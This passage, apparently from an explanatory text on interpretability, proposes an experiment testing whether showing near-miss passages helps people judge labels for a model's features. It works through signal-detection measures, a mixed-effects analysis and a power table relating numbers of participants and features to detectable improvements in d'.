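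With a $d'$ of 1.03 and no lean, the user would have been right about 70% of the time. So about 5 of the 15 points gained with the second interface come from losing the lean, and the other 10 come from telling the labels apart better. A panel that only made people more suspicious could produce the 5-point gain without helping them tell the labels apart.

### A proposed experiment

Suppose researchers want to know whether showing near misses helps people validate labels. They could compare two interfaces with the same label, examples, histogram, output words and text box. Each would also show ten passages on which the feature doesn't activate. One interface would show random passages, and the other would show passages chosen for their similarity to activating text. Because both show the same number of passages, extra reading couldn't explain a difference in the results.

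The study would use 80 features, each with one correct label and one wrong label. Raters who don't know the activations would decide which reserved passages fit each label. None of these passages would appear in the interface. The researchers would keep a feature only if, on these passages, its correct label had at least 80% coverage and 80% sensitivity and its wrong label clearly failed. This rule excludes features with no clear meaning, so the results wouldn't apply to them.

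The result could depend on which wrong labels the researchers plant. Silent near misses are good at exposing broad labels, so a study that planted only broad labels would exaggerate the new panel's benefit. A fairer set would have 32 labels that are too broad, 32 that are too narrow and 16 borrowed from similar features. The researchers should also report results for each kind.

Software would randomly assign each participant to one interface. Participants wouldn't use both, because those who started with the near-miss panel might keep thinking of near misses after it disappeared, although that design would need fewer people. Each person would judge 40 different features, 20 with the correct label and 20 with the wrong one. Across participants, every feature would appear equally often with each label and in each interface, so an easy feature couldn't give either interface an advantage.

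After each decision, participants would say how confident they are and choose which of two new passages activates the feature, as in the image experiments. This would help identify people who reject a wrong label but have no better idea of what the feature does. Participants should be people who might use such a tool but had no part in designing it. In the evaluation by Liu and colleagues, both human raters were co-authors.

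The analysis would estimate how likely a participant is to accept a label:

$$z(P_{\text{accept}}) = a + bL + eI + gLI + \text{person} + \text{feature}$$

$L$ is +½ for a correct label and −½ for a wrong one, and $I$ is 1 for the near-miss panel and 0 for the random panel. With the random panel, $b$ is $d'$ and $a$ is the lean towards accepting, $-c$. The near-miss panel changes the lean by $e$ and $d'$ by $g$, so the main question is whether $g$ is positive.

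The last two terms account for differences among people and among features. Some people accept more readily or judge better than others, some features are harder, and the panel may help more with some features than with others. Treating people and features as samples lets the researchers assess whether the result would hold for new people and new features. If they treated all 4,800 decisions as independent, they could mistake a benefit on a few features for a general one.

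### How many people and features?

One user's results would settle very little. In the invented example, $d'$ improved by 0.65, but the 95% confidence interval for that improvement runs from about −0.16 to 1.47. In a full study with 40 decisions per person, the standard error of the average improvement would be roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{2(\sigma_p^2 + \sigma_e^2)}{N} + \frac{\sigma_f^2}{K}}$$

$N$ is the number of people per interface and $K$ is the number of features. True $d'$ varies between people by $\sigma_p$, and the error in measuring one person's $d'$ is $\sigma_e$. The panel's benefit varies between features by $\sigma_f$.

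Forty decisions give a measurement error of about 0.46. The other two values, 0.5 for differences between people and 0.6 for differences between features, are guesses. The table shows how large the true improvement must be for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level.

| People per interface | Features | Smallest improvement in $d'$ |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 40 | 1.13 |
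| 30 | 40 | 0.56 |
| 60 | 40 | 0.44 |
| 60 | 80 | 0.40 |
| 200 | 40 | 0.33 |
| Unlimited | 40 | 0.27 |
| Unlimited | 10 | 0.53 |

A study with 120 people and 80 features could detect an improvement of 0.40, which would raise accuracy from about 70% to 76% for a user with no bias toward either answer. Each feature would get 60 judgements, or 15 for each combination of interface and label. Three annotators, the number Jin and colleagues used to check their automatic judge, would be far too few for this comparison.

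The last row shows why recruiting more people can't make up for using too few features. With only ten features, the researchers could learn exactly how much the panel helps on those ten and still not know whether it helps on others.

At two minutes per feature, each participant would need 80 minutes plus training, probably spread over two sessions. Harder features could take much longer, as they did in the bird study. A pilot with 20 people and 20 features would show how long the task takes and give rough estimates of the two values guessed here. If the panel's benefit varied twice as much between features as assumed, a study with 120 people and 80 features could detect only improvements of about 0.5 or more.
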